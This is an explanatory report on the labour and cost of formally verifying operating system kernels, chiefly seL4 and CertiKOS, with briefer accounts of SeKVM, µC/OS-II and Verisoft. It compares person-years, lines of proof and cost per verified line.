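# What it costs to build and maintain a formally verified operating system kernel

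## What is a verified kernel, and what has to be proved?

A formally verified operating system kernel comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code does what a written specification requires. The first general-purpose kernel with such a proof was seL4, which a team based at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales verified in 2009. The kernel has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, but in *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) put the proof at about 20 person-years of work. It took that much work because of what a kernel does and what the proof has to establish.

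### What a kernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's kernel mode, with full control of the hardware, and keeps programs apart. Applications run in user mode, where they can use the hardware only as the operating system allows. For each program, the kernel sets up tables that translate the program's memory addresses into physical ones, so no program can reach another's memory unless the kernel has arranged for them to share it. A timer interrupts whatever is running and returns the processor to the kernel, so no program can hold the processor forever. To use anything outside its own memory, a program must make a system call, a request that the kernel checks before acting on it. In seL4, the kernel checks these requests using capabilities, which are tokens it stores on a program's behalf. Each capability gives the program certain rights over one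 object.

Nothing beneath the kernel can contain a fault in it, so a single kernel bug can undo the isolation of every program on the machine. In May 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned of such a bug, nicknamed Copy Fail, in almost all Linux distributions with kernels released since 2017. It let a user without special rights alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read, and use that change to take full control of the system. According to the University of Toronto's notice on Copy Fail (2026), the bug allowed a write of four bytes. Attackers could also break out of a container, a software package that has its own view of the system but shares the host's kernel, and reach other customers' work on the same host.

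The Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of source code, all of it privileged. A microkernel keeps only the few mechanisms that must run with privilege and moves device drivers, file systems and network code into ordinary programs. The kernel that remains is usually about 10,000 lines, small enough to make a complete proof feasible. If one of the ordinary programs fails or is compromised, the damage stays inside it. Heiser (2025) reports in *The seL4 Microkernel* that his own group studied known Linux compromises in the most severe class and found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to a lower severity. The services moved out of the kernel must still be written or ported, which Heiser concedes is significant work.

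A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and isolates them from each other, as a kernel does with programs. Each virtual machine can contain a whole operating system such as Linux. seL4 can serve as a hypervisor as well as a microkernel.

Anyone who runs AI agents that write and execute code depends directly on this isolation, because the agents may run code that no person has read. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* describes one precaution, in which a user-mode imitation of the Linux kernel handles the agent's system calls so that the agent's code never interacts directly with the host's kernel. Agent Sandbox can also give each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

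### Specification and functional correctness

Testing cannot show that a program has no bugs left. The 2010 version of *seL4*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives a fragment of C as an example: if x is smaller than y, divide x by y; otherwise divide y by x. Two tests, with x = 4 and y = 2 and with x = 8 and y = 16, execute every line and take both branches without an error. Yet the fragment divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, or when x is −1 and y is 0. A careful tester would spot both cases here, but nobody can be sure of spotting every such case in a program of 10,000 lines.

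A proof of correctness needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the code must do. seL4's specification, written in mathematical logic, gives the format of each system call's arguments, the errors the call can return and its effect on the system. Functional correctness means that the code behaves as its specification says for every input. Proving this for seL4 also rules out many common kinds of bug, because the specification does not allow the kernel to overrun a buffer, follow a null pointer or get stuck in an endless loop.

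Klein and colleagues accept the cynical objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they argue that people are more likely to spot errors in the specification, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation. People can also prove properties of the specification itself. Isolation requires such proofs, because functional correctness alone does not establish that programs are kept apart. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proofs that the team added for this purpose. They show that, in a correctly configured system, seL4 prevents programs from changing data without authorisation (integrity) or learning it without authorisation (confidentiality). The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through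 which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

### Refinement

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that gives the processor to one thread after another, a thread being a sequence of instructions that a program is executing. seL4's specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. But the code keeps a queue of threads for each priority, searches from the highest priority down, and takes the first ready thread it finds. The specification allows every choice the code can make.

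This relation is called refinement. A detailed description refines an abstract one if every behaviour of the detailed description is also a possible behaviour of the abstract one. Klein and colleagues prove it by treating both descriptions as machines that step from state to state. They define a relation R that pairs a detailed state s, with its queues and pointers, with an abstract state σ that represents the same situation in terms of sets and trees. Then they show, for every kind of step:

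*If R(σ, s) holds and the detailed machine can step from s to s′, then the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

Because R is the same for every step, the argument can be repeated over a run of any length. If the two machines start in related states, every run of the detailed machine has a matching run of the abstract one. R has to be equality for anything visible from outside the kernel, so a program cannot observe a difference between the two machines. The steps include those of user programs, which the model allows to change any memory they have access to in any way. The theorem therefore holds for hostile programs as well as well-behaved ones.

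### Invariants, and why they are expensive

R alone is not enough to prove a single step, because kernel code relies on facts about memory that are supposed to hold whenever an operation begins. These facts are invariants, properties of the kernel's state that every operation must preserve.

Suppose threads A, B and C wait in one scheduler queue. The queue is a doubly linked list, in which the kernel's record for each thread links to the next thread and the previous one. To remove B, the kernel follows B's links to find its neighbours, then links A forward to C and C back to A. This works only if B's links lead to A and C. If B's back link led somewhere else, the same instructions would overwrite whatever was there. So the invariant requires that every back link leads to the right neighbour, that every element of the list is a thread record, and that every active thread is in one of the queues.

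The few functions that insert and remove threads are the easy part to check, but even they break the invariant briefly. The list is malformed after A links forward to C and before C links back to A, so the proof has to show that nothing else relies on the list being well formed during that time. seL4's designers made this easier by keeping interrupts off during almost all kernel execution.

The expense comes from the rest of the kernel, because code outside the scheduler can also break the queue. The queue lies in the same memory as everything else, and a C function can write to any address it has a pointer to. For example, the kernel may delete a thread and reuse its memory for a table of memory addresses. If the thread was still in the queue, A now links forward to something that is not a thread record, and the next search of the queue reads garbage, even though the scheduler's own code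 has no error. The verifiers therefore have to prove that every kernel operation preserves the queue invariant, including deleting a thread, mapping memory and sending a message. If developers later add an operation, the verifiers have to prove that it preserves every existing invariant, and any new invariant has to be proved for all the existing operations.

Klein and colleagues (2009) proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated. Some took little effort. For example, the proof assistant can often prove automatically that each reference leads to an object of the expected type, except where the kernel deletes an object or converts its memory to another type. Most of the effort went into invariants specific to seL4's algorithms. One of these requires that if a reply capability (a single-use right to answer a message) exists anywhere in memory, the thread it refers to is waiting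 for a reply. In the part of the verification that deals with the kernel's design, about 80% of the properties the team proved concerned preserving invariants.

Ordinary kernels depend on invariants too, but nobody has to prove that the code keeps them. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-46300* describes a Linux flaw from 2026 in which a routine that merges network buffers broke "the invariant relied on by later in-place writers". The routine lost a marker for memory shared with other parts of the system. Decryption code elsewhere in the kernel checks for that marker before it writes over a buffer, so without the marker it could overwrite cached file contents.

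### The three layers of seL4

The seL4 team put a layer between the specification, which uses sets of threads, and the C code, which uses pointers, so that no single proof had to handle both the design and the details of C.

The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes what the kernel does but not how it does it. The executable specification below it, 13,000 lines long, sets out the algorithms and data structures. It gives the scheduler priorities and queues, for example, and uses a linked list for a structure that the abstract specification treats as a tree. To produce this layer, the kernel's developers wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the proof assistant's logic. The bottom layer is the C code, which the developers wrote by hand after the prototype, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need supporting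 software much bigger than the kernel.

Two refinement proofs join the layers. With M_A, M_E and M_C for the machines that the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code describe, the theorems are short:

- M_E refines M_A.
- M_C refines M_E.

Since refinement carries over from one layer to the next, M_C refines M_A: the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

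In the proof connecting the two specifications, the team found design flaws, such as missing checks on input from user programs, or a side effect halfway through an operation that broke an invariant. The errors in the C code were shallower, mostly typing mistakes and misreadings of the specification. On Arm processors, for instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for zero. Many of these errors could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

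The middle layer also affects the cost. According to Klein and colleagues (2014), about 90% of the invariants belong to the proof between the two specifications, so most of the whole-kernel reasoning takes place before C pointers and machine words are involved. They also describe a proof that the compiled binary matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

Every such proof rests on assumptions about hardware and tools. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for seL4, including that the processor works as modelled and that about 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.

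The record since 2009 is consistent with the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. The Foundation looks after the kernel, so it is not a neutral source, but it also reports defects in the parts without proofs, including the start-up code and the multicore version. This contrast within one code base is more persuasive than the lack of defects in verified code alone, even allowing for multicore code being harder to get right.

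### Kinds of proof and units of cost

Almost all of the seL4 proof is interactive. In an interactive proof, a person, or nowadays an AI, writes the argument step by step, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL; others use Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. This method can handle any property that a person can state and argue for. In an automated proof, a solver searches for the argument. Programmers annotate the code with what each function expects and guarantees, and the solver tries to prove that the code meets these annotations, with few or no hand-written steps. The proof about seL4's compiled binary is largely automated, but it starts from the C code and the binary instead of annotations. According to Heiser, a chain of tools translates both into a common form, splits them into small pieces and passes these to several solvers, which try to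 prove that matching pieces have the same meaning.

Researchers usually report the effort behind a proof as labour or as size. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and a person-month is a twelfth of that. Size is measured in lines of code (the kernel's source text) and lines of proof (the script that the proof assistant checks). The number of proof lines depends heavily on what is counted. In 2009 the two refinement proofs of seL4 came to 110,000 and 55,000 lines, while the total with libraries, supporting framework and machine-generated proofs was 200,000. By January 2025, after the team had added further properties and processors, Heiser put the total for all seL4 proofs at well over a million lines.

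## How many person-years did seL4 take?

The seL4 team spent about 23 person-years on the kernel and on the proof that its C code meets the specification. A little over two of these went into the kernel and the rest into the proof. The work ran from April 2005 to July 2009, the equivalent of about five people working full time. Almost every published figure comes from the team, and the most detailed account is the 2014 article by Klein and colleagues. They describe their numbers for the kernel and the original proof as rough, conservative estimates, but for most of the later proofs they counted each contributor's effort week by week.

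### The kernel and its first proof

The Haskell prototype took about 24 person-months, including design, documentation and testing. The C code took two more person-months, and the developers finished a first translation from Haskell in three weeks. The 2010 version of *seL4* adds the four person-months spent writing the abstract specification, for a total of about 30. The 2014 article counts the specification as part of the proof, which leaves 2.2 person-years for the kernel.

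The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of these went into reusable tools and libraries, such as a precise model of how C programs use memory, a program that translates C code into Isabelle/HOL, and collections of general lemmas. The other 11 went into the two refinement proofs for seL4 itself. The design proof, which connects the abstract specification to the executable one, took eight person-years. The C proof, which connects the executable specification to the C code, took slightly less than three.

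The team intended this split of almost 3:1. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser recalls that the verifiers preferred to work on the design proof. They therefore made the Haskell prototype as close to the C code as they could, so that the C proof would cover little besides the details of C.

Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the design proof, and showing that the steps of the two machines correspond took the other 20%. The invariants therefore took about 6.4 person-years, more than half of all the work specific to seL4 and nearly three times what the kernel took to design and write. The C proof took less effort partly because the team's framework let it avoid proving any invariants about the C code. A UCLA group that tried to verify a version of Unix in the 1970s also concluded that invariants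 dominated the effort.

Klein and colleagues expect that a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same method, would take six person-years, or eight including the kernel itself. The nine person-years spent on tools and libraries would not recur, and experience would cut the remaining 11 to six. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein (2010) more cautiously estimated ten person-years, "maybe 8", for the verification alone, and only if the same team took on a similar code base. Both forecasts come from people who had just spent years learning how to do the work, so a new team should expect to need more.

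### Why several totals circulate

Writers quote anything from 11 to 25 person-years for seL4, depending on how much of the project they include.

| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 11 | The two refinement proofs of seL4 |
| 12 | Klein's 2010 figure for verifying the kernel, without tools and libraries |
| 20 | The two refinement proofs plus 9 person-years of tools and libraries |
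| 22.7 | The proofs, tools and libraries, both specifications and the kernel |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |

The difference between 11 and 12 person-years probably comes from rounding and from whether the total includes work on the specifications. The abstract specification took four months and the translator for the executable specification took three, which brings 11 person-years to about 11.6.

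Sources differ on what the 25 person-years cover. Klein attributes them to the verification alone, but *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also includes design, documentation and implementation. The web page's description fits the itemised figures better, because it leaves a gap of only 2.3 person-years, which the exploratory work and abandoned models could account for.

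Toby Murray (2015), one of the verifiers, wrote on the seL4 mailing list that people often quoted a raw figure of 25 person-years around 2012, and that the 2014 article should now replace it. He was answering a question about a magazine article's claim that a kernel like seL4 costs 25 times as much to develop as one with no verification or testing. Murray thought the ratio might come from an old rule that a small teaching kernel takes about one person-year to write. But he considered the comparison meaningless because it sets verified software against software that nobody has checked.

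The counts of proof lines differ for a similar reason. The 165,000 figure covers only the two refinement proofs, while the often-quoted 200,000 is the total. Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, but that cannot be quite right because the total includes machine-generated proofs. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives "more than 150,000", which fits either count. The 165,000 figure better measures the work specific to this kernel. Heiser uses it in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), though he argues that dividing it by the lines of code gives a meaningless number.

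Lines of proof are a fair guide to effort, at least within this group. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) examined nine projects connected with seL4 and found a strong linear relationship between lines of proof and person-weeks, both for projects and for individuals. The original proof roughly fits this pattern. The design proof has 110,000 lines and took eight person-years, or about 1,150 lines per person-month. The rate for the C proof is a little over 1,500 lines per person-month.

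### The later proofs

The later integrity and confidentiality proofs took far less effort than the first proof, because the team could reason about the abstract specification and use refinement to extend the results to the C code.

Integrity suits this approach well because it can be stated as a condition on the kernel's state before and after each call, and refinement preserves every statement of that form. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell et al., 2011) works through the specification's functions from the bottom of the call graph to the top, proving that each one changes only what the access policy allows and that no program ends up with more authority than the policy grants.

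seL4's record of which capability derives from which shows how much easier this is on the abstract level. In the C code, the record is a linked list that runs through the capabilities of many programs, so when a program rearranges its own capabilities, the kernel may have to update a pointer stored next to another program's capability. A proof about the C code would have to distinguish these harmless writes from forbidden ones. The abstract specification represents the record as a map from each capability to its parent, so the change stays within the program's own data.

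The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months. Sewell and colleagues originally reported about ten, but the week-by-week count later lowered the figure. How much effort the team saved by not proving integrity directly about the C code is less certain, because its estimates disagree. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) cites an estimate that the direct proof would have taken on the order of 25 person-years, 40 times as much. The 2014 article puts the saving at one order of magnitude, which implies that the direct proof would have taken about six person-years. Nobody has tried it. Even the lower estimate implies a saving of more than five person-years, but only for a team that has already proved functional correctness.

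Confidentiality needed more work, because refinement does not preserve it automatically. Suppose the specification allows a call to return either of two results. C code that returns one of them is correct, but it might choose between them by looking at another program's secret. The team therefore had to remove every choice from the specification whose outcome a program could observe, and then repair the existing proofs to match. The effort came to 40.7 person-months in three parts:

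- 1.8 for changing the scheduler so that its decisions do not carry information between programs
- 18.5 for making the specification deterministic and updating the proofs
- 20.4 for the confidentiality proofs themselves

Some sources give 51 person-months for the same work. Murray and colleagues published that figure in 2013 as the sum of rough estimates for these three parts (2, 23 and 26 person-months). The 2014 article replaced those estimates with the more careful count, so 40.7 person-months is the figure to use.

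The team avoided some further work by restricting how people may configure the system. For example, seL4 deletes an object when its last capability disappears, so a program that deletes its own capability could find out whether another program still holds one. Interrupt delivery could leak information in a similar way. The team assumed that device interrupts are off, so drivers have to poll their devices, instead of rewriting this code. It also assumed that every capability that crosses a boundary between programs has an inaccessible spare copy. The proof, which took 40.7 person-months, therefore applies only to systems that accept these limits.

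Both results took little effort because working with the abstract specification left the verifiers with much less proof to write. The integrity proof has 10,500 lines and the confidentiality proof 27,756. The verifiers did not write proofs any faster. They produced about 1,400 lines per person-month for each, which is within the range of the original proof, although the sources do not all count lines in the same way.

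The proof about the compiled binary took roughly two person-years. Two people from different institutions worked on it for 20 months alongside other projects, so this figure is less precise. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the verification from 9,500 lines of C to the binary, leaving out the assembly routines and the accesses that control the hardware.

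The team also spent five person-months on a heavily optimised path for messages between programs. They spent another two person-years on a formal language for describing which program holds which capabilities, and on a proof linking these descriptions to the abstract specification. With all these additions, the total by 2014 was about 31 person-years, not counting re-proving the kernel after later changes.

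### The bugs that the proofs uncovered

The C proof uncovered 144 bugs, in addition to the 16 that testing, student projects and early use of the kernel had already exposed. The team verified 7,500 lines of C in 2009, so the total of 160 bugs is about one for every 47 lines. More thorough testing could find more than a tenth of a kernel's bugs, since this code was new and nobody had yet tested it as thoroughly as a vendor would before a release.

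The design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half corrected errors in the algorithms or the design, and the rest only made the proof easier, as did 54 of the changes to the C code. Klein and colleagues consider this freedom to change the kernel essential to finishing in the time available. Their effort figures are therefore a poor guide to how much work it would take to verify an existing kernel whose developers will not change it.

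The team found fewer problems during later proofs. Verifying the optimised message path revealed a few defects in rare cases. The checks that fixed them increased the time per message from 224 to 259 processor cycles, and further optimisation reduced it to 227. The integrity proof required no changes to the code or the specification, because the team had already removed a few access control violations found during an earlier proof. In the binary proof, the verifiers found no compiler errors, only small mismatches between the compiler's treatment of C and their own model.

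### What a line of verified code cost

Published costs per line for seL4 range from $127 to $700. For each figure, the table also shows the implied cost of a person-year, assuming the kernel has 8,700 lines of C.

| Source | Work included | Person-years | Cost per line | Implied cost of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2010 | Whole project | 25 | $700 | $244,000 |
| Klein, 2010 | Kernel verification only | 12 | under $350 | under $254,000 |
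| Klein, 2010 | Forecast for a similar kernel | 8 to 10 | about $230 | $200,000 to $250,000 |
| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | Kernel and correctness proof | 22.7 | $362 | $139,000 |
| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | Forecast for a new kernel, proof included | 8 | $127 | $138,000 |

Most of the drop from $700 to $362 comes from the price of labour, which in the 2014 calculation is little more than half the earlier level. The amount of work differs by only a tenth. Estimates for other projects are therefore better based on person-years and local salaries.

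The team and its partners have advertised a cost of $200 to $400 per line. This range comes from *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by NICTA and General Dynamics, a defence company that planned to use seL4 in its products. The upper end roughly matches the $362 per line for the correctness proof. The lower end is a forecast that the next such project would cost half as much. The white paper also gives $78 per line for the security proofs, which would bring the total to $440, above the advertised range.

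That $78 per line appears to use the outdated estimate for confidentiality. At the 2014 article's labour price, it corresponds to about 59 person-months, almost exactly the sum of the old 51 for confidentiality and 7.4 for integrity. With the revised estimate of 40.7 person-months for confidentiality, the security proofs cost about $64 per line.

The seL4 team usually compares this effort with that of Pistachio, an earlier microkernel from the same family that was developed by ordinary methods. Pistachio's developers in Karlsruhe needed about six person-years, building on their experience with a previous kernel. The team also used SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the size of the code, and got four person-years for seL4.

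seL4 took 22.7 person-years, almost four times the effort for Pistachio and nearly six times the SLOCCount estimate. Klein and colleagues write that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software, but they are comparing the SLOCCount estimate with their forecast of eight person-years for the next kernel.

In 2016, Heiser put the gap between seL4 and Pistachio at a factor of two to three, excluding the one-off investment in tools and libraries. The person-years are consistent with this. Without the nine spent on tools and libraries, seL4 took 13.7, which is 2.3 times Pistachio's six. But the corresponding cost he gives, just under $400 per line, is close to the 2014 article's $362, which includes the tools. Without them, the cost would be about $220 per line. He also makes the fair point that Pistachio's six person-years leave out the later hunt for bugs.

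Designing and coding seL4 took only 2.2 person-years, so the correctness proof raised the effort for this kernel about tenfold. The comparisons above instead use Pistachio's development effort as the estimate for seL4 without a proof.

The comparison with certified software is more favourable. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, have seven levels of assurance. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of the second-highest level, EAL6, at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4. seL4 cost about $3.1 million at the 2014 labour price. The team's 2009 paper gave the EAL6 figures as $10,000 per line and $87 million, which the 2014 article retracts as "an embarrassing typo". seL4's proof also covers more than certification requires, since even the highest level, EAL7, does not require a formal link between the design model and the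 code.

According to Potts and colleagues, however, the rule of thumb includes certifying a system as well as designing and implementing it, so it covers more than seL4's figure does. Heiser cites a similar figure of about $1,000 per line, which also includes evaluation and certification. The software company Green Hills made that estimate around 2006 for its own high-assurance microkernel.

Klein conceded that the comparison "is not entirely fair", because certification involves more than verification and deals mostly with security properties instead of functional correctness. But he considered functional correctness at least as hard to prove as any one security property, and verification the most expensive part of certification. His conclusion that the proof is cheaper also depends on the price of labour. At the 2014 price, the seL4 project could have spent another $638 per line on certification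 before reaching $1,000. At the price Klein used in 2010, and counting the whole project, it could have spent only another $300.

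## What did CertiKOS and other interactively proved kernels take?

CertiKOS, a family of kernels from Zhong Shao's group at Yale University, needed far less labour than seL4. The first version, for a single processor core, took about one person-year, and the multicore version, mC2, took another two. The totals are lower partly because the group divides a kernel into thin layers, and partly because the kernels are simpler and the totals exclude some of the work.

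### Layers

Any C function in seL4 might break the scheduler queue, whereas CertiKOS gives code above the queue's layer no access to the queue's memory.

Gu, Koenig and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, build each layer from a module M of C or assembly code and two specifications. The lower one, L₁, describes the operations that M can use. The upper one, L₂, describes the operations that M offers to the code above it. The verifiers prove in Coq (now Rocq) that M running on L₁ behaves as L₂ requires, and these results combine:

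*If M₁ running on L₀ implements L₁, and M₂ running on L₁ implements L₂, then M₁ and M₂ together, running on L₀, implement L₂.*

The lowest specification describes an x86 processor, and the highest describes the kernel's system calls.

The group verified the thread queue in two steps. The first specification closely follows the C code but uses array indices instead of pointers, so it is easy to match with the code. The second represents the queue as a plain list, and the proof that connects it to the first involves no C. Code in higher layers can access only the list, so it cannot break the links between thread records, and the group did not have to prove again that this code preserves them.

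This works only if a module's specification fully describes its behaviour for the code above it. Gu and colleagues call such a specification deep. Any two modules that implement it must behave identically in every program that uses them. A specification that only defines a function's result if the function finishes is not deep, because a function that loops forever would also satisfy it.

Layering restricts how developers can write the kernel. Two modules can share a layer only if they have the same view of the kernel's state. If a module needs details that a layer hides, the developers have to move the module further down or change the layer's specification.

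### The single-core kernel

The most realistic of the first kernels, mCertiKOS-hyp, has 37 layers and about 3,000 lines of C and assembly, and it can run Linux as a guest. Gu and colleagues report that planning and developing the base kernel took 9.5 person-months, and that linking the layers and generating the executable code took two more. Turning the base kernel into a hypervisor took another 1.5 person-months. Two other variants took half a person-month each, and one of these, for embedded systems, drops virtual memory and user mode.

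The hypervisor therefore took 13 person-months. The paper also gives a figure of "less than one person year" for this kernel, which is consistent with that total only if it excludes the two months spent on linking and code generation.

The group proved that any program that runs safely on the top specification behaves the same way on the kernel and the modelled processor. The proof covers assembly code, page tables and most of the kernel's initialisation. The group started from CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, and modified it to compile one layer at a time. The person-months appear to cover only the kernel, not the compiler or the theory of layers.

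About 300 lines of C and 170 of assembly remained unverified, including the first start-up routine and the program loader. The proof also does not cover device drivers or the assembler that produces the final machine code.

### mC2 and fine-grained locking

On a machine with several cores, another core can change shared data between any two instructions. A kernel can avoid most of this with one big lock that lets only one core run kernel code at a time. With fine-grained locking, each shared data structure has its own lock, so several cores can work in the kernel at once. Reid's *CertiKOS*, a set of notes on the mC2 paper, cites a measurement in which a big lock added about 40% overhead on three cores.

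To verify fine-grained locking, the Yale group records each operation on shared data as an event in a log. Replaying the log gives the current state of the data. When verifying one core's code, the group represents all the other cores by a function ε, which takes the log so far and returns the events that those cores add next. The code then behaves like a sequential program that queries ε before it touches shared data. Private operations need no query, because other cores cannot affect them.

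The proof must hold for every ε that meets certain conditions, such as that other cores eventually release their locks. The verifiers then show that each core meets the conditions the others rely on, so they can combine the separate proofs into one for the whole machine.

mC2's ticket lock shows how the layers help. A core that wants the lock takes the next number and waits until the lock serves that number. According to the guide to the source code of CertiKOS, two layers establish that this code works correctly, and two more turn it into a single event in which a core acquires the lock. Code that uses the lock, such as a shared queue, can then ignore the counters and the waiting.

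The last step requires a proof that the waiting ends. If the hardware runs every core within *n* steps and every core releases the lock within *m* steps, the loop ends after at most *n* × *m* × (number of cores) iterations.

This proof work uncovered a bug in code that had passed all the group's tests. The original code made a core wait only while the number being served was smaller than the core's ticket. After the ticket counter overflowed, a core could receive ticket 0 and take the lock immediately while another core still held it. The verifiers also found that a queue from a popular operating systems textbook could leave a thread asleep forever.

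mC2 has 6,500 lines of C and assembly. Its developers spent about one person-year on the framework for concurrency and another on verifying the kernel's new features. They count about 5,200 lines of additional specifications, 40,000 lines of definitions, lemmas and invariants, and 50,000 lines of proof scripts for the new concurrency features. Reid believes that these figures leave out the earlier single-core proof, and the developers' own wording supports this. About a third of the additional material is redundant and semi-automatically generated, but as Reid points out, someone still has to maintain it.

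Building mC2 would have taken more than two person-years without the earlier kernel. The mC2 team reused that kernel's compiler, layer library and tools for verifying C and assembly with few changes. Layers that use only private data carried over directly.

The published totals for CertiKOS differ because they include different parts of this earlier work. Shao (2018), in *CertiKOS*, lists one person-year for the single-core kernels, half a person-year for interrupts and device drivers, half for security proofs, and two for mC2. These add up to four person-years, but the same slides give a total of less than three. The lower total fits if it covers only the single-core kernels and mC2. But mC2 also uses the work on interrupts, so it took at least 3.5 person-years in all.

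mC2's main theorem extends the single-core one to several cores:

*For every program P, anything P can do when it runs with the kernel on the multicore machine, it can also do on the top specification.*

The developers also proved that every system call eventually returns. They did not verify the boot loader, the program loader, the code that initialises the processors or some of the drivers. Reid also lists as unverified the code that makes other cores discard outdated address translations. In the hardware model, all cores see atomic memory operations in a single order. Real x86 processors are less strict. The developers expect the proof to hold for them too, but left the formal argument for later.

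### SeKVM

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the Linux kernel together have more than two million lines of code. That was too much code to verify in full, so Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, split KVM in two. A small core, KCore, runs with the highest privilege and controls all access to the virtual machines' data. The rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel run with less privilege, and the proof treats them as potentially hostile.

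The main theorem is that neither other virtual machines nor the untrusted part of the hypervisor can read or alter a virtual machine's private data unless that machine deliberately shares it. The theorem holds however the untrusted part behaves, so it does not show that the untrusted part works correctly.

The Columbia University team, which included CertiKOS developer Ronghui Gu, used the same kind of layers but had to strengthen them. Suppose KCore holds a lock while it writes a wrong entry into a virtual machine's memory table and then corrects it. The lock keeps other software from using the table, but the hardware on another core can still read it before the correction and expose someone else's data. CertiKOS's method would accept this code because the final table is correct. The new layers keep every intermediate write visible in the specification, so the proof fails for this code.

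KCore has 3,800 lines of C and assembly, only 500 of which came from the original KVM. The Coq development has 32,700 lines, including 6,000 lines of specifications for 34 layers and 4,800 lines for the security proofs. The Coq work took two person-years. Separating the core from the rest of KVM took another person-year, although the team changed only about 1,500 lines of existing KVM code.

Most of the bugs appeared during the security proofs rather than the proof that KCore matches its specification. In one case, KCore checked who owned the first 4 KB page of a 2 MB block of memory and assumed that the other 511 pages had the same owner. The specification contained the same mistake, so proving that KCore matched it would not have exposed the bug.

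The proof does not cover side channels such as timing, and it assumes the compiler is correct. KCore also uses 10,100 lines of cryptographic code that have a separate proof, and the team did not link that proof to its own. In a companion paper, Li, Li and colleagues verify several versions of KVM using a hardware model that includes caches and stored address translations.

### µC/OS-II

µC/OS-II is a commercial kernel for embedded real-time systems. It is preemptive: an interrupt can stop the kernel's own code at most points and switch to another task. seL4 avoids this by keeping interrupts off almost all the time.

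*A Practical Verification Framework for Preemptive OS Kernels* (Xu et al., 2016) handles interrupts by tracking which code may use which data. When kernel code turns interrupts off, it gains exclusive use of the data it shares with interrupt handlers. It may break an invariant of that data while interrupts are off, but must restore it before turning them back on. The paper extends this rule to interrupts of several priorities, where one handler can interrupt another.

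The team proved that the system calls it covered match their specifications for any application code. It also proved that the kernel's mutexes (locks for tasks) prevent priority inversion, in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one that holds no lock. The second result applies only if no task ever holds two mutexes at once, because the team found a counterexample for nested use.

The proof covers 1,316 lines of C, excluding comments and blank lines, and 63% of the frequently used functions. It omits task creation and deletion, and some calls similar to those already verified. Unlike seL4's proofs, it does not cover virtual memory or security.

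The Coq development has about 216,000 lines, far more than the kernel's code. The general framework makes up 76,000 of these, and most of the rest is libraries, specifications and generated code specific to µC/OS-II. Only 35,000 lines directly verify the kernel's modules.

The framework took four of the 5.5 person-years. The first module, a message queue with 240 lines of C, took one more. The team then verified the remaining modules, about 900 lines, in half a person-year. They verified over seven times as many lines per person-year as for the message queue, mostly because the tools, libraries and invariants were already in place.

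The team could make only minor changes to the µC/OS-II code, which made the proof harder. For example, the kernel records waiting tasks in a compact bitmap, and the team had to relate the individual bits to an abstract queue. Xu and colleagues write that a simple linked list would have been much easier to verify.

### Verisoft

The German Verisoft project, which ran from 2003 to 2007, aimed for an unbroken chain of proof from the logic gates of a processor to an email program. The public part included the processor, a compiler, a kernel, a simple operating system and applications. Its manager, Tom in der Rieden, estimated the effort for all of this at 30 person-years, at a time when a proof assistant had checked about three-quarters of the proofs. The German government provided €14.8 million, but the money also paid for confidential work with industry partners, so the cost per person-year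 can't be calculated from these figures.

Verisoft's kernel has two parts. The lower part, CVM, gives each program its own virtual machine. The team proved that a processor running CVM behaves as if the programs and an abstract kernel ran side by side. The upper part, VAMOS, has about 3,000 lines and contains the scheduler, which the team proved to be fair. Trustworthy Systems cites about 245,000 proof steps for Verisoft as a whole. The compiler needed 85,000 lines of proof for 1,500 lines of code.

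Some design choices made Verisoft's work easier. The kernel is written mainly in a language that resembles C but forbids pointer arithmetic and unsafe type conversions. The project's scientific director, Wolfgang Paul, considered even a hundredfold slowdown acceptable if it simplified verification. The kernel runs only on the project's own processor. Verisoft did not investigate security policies such as the isolation properties of seL4 and SeKVM.

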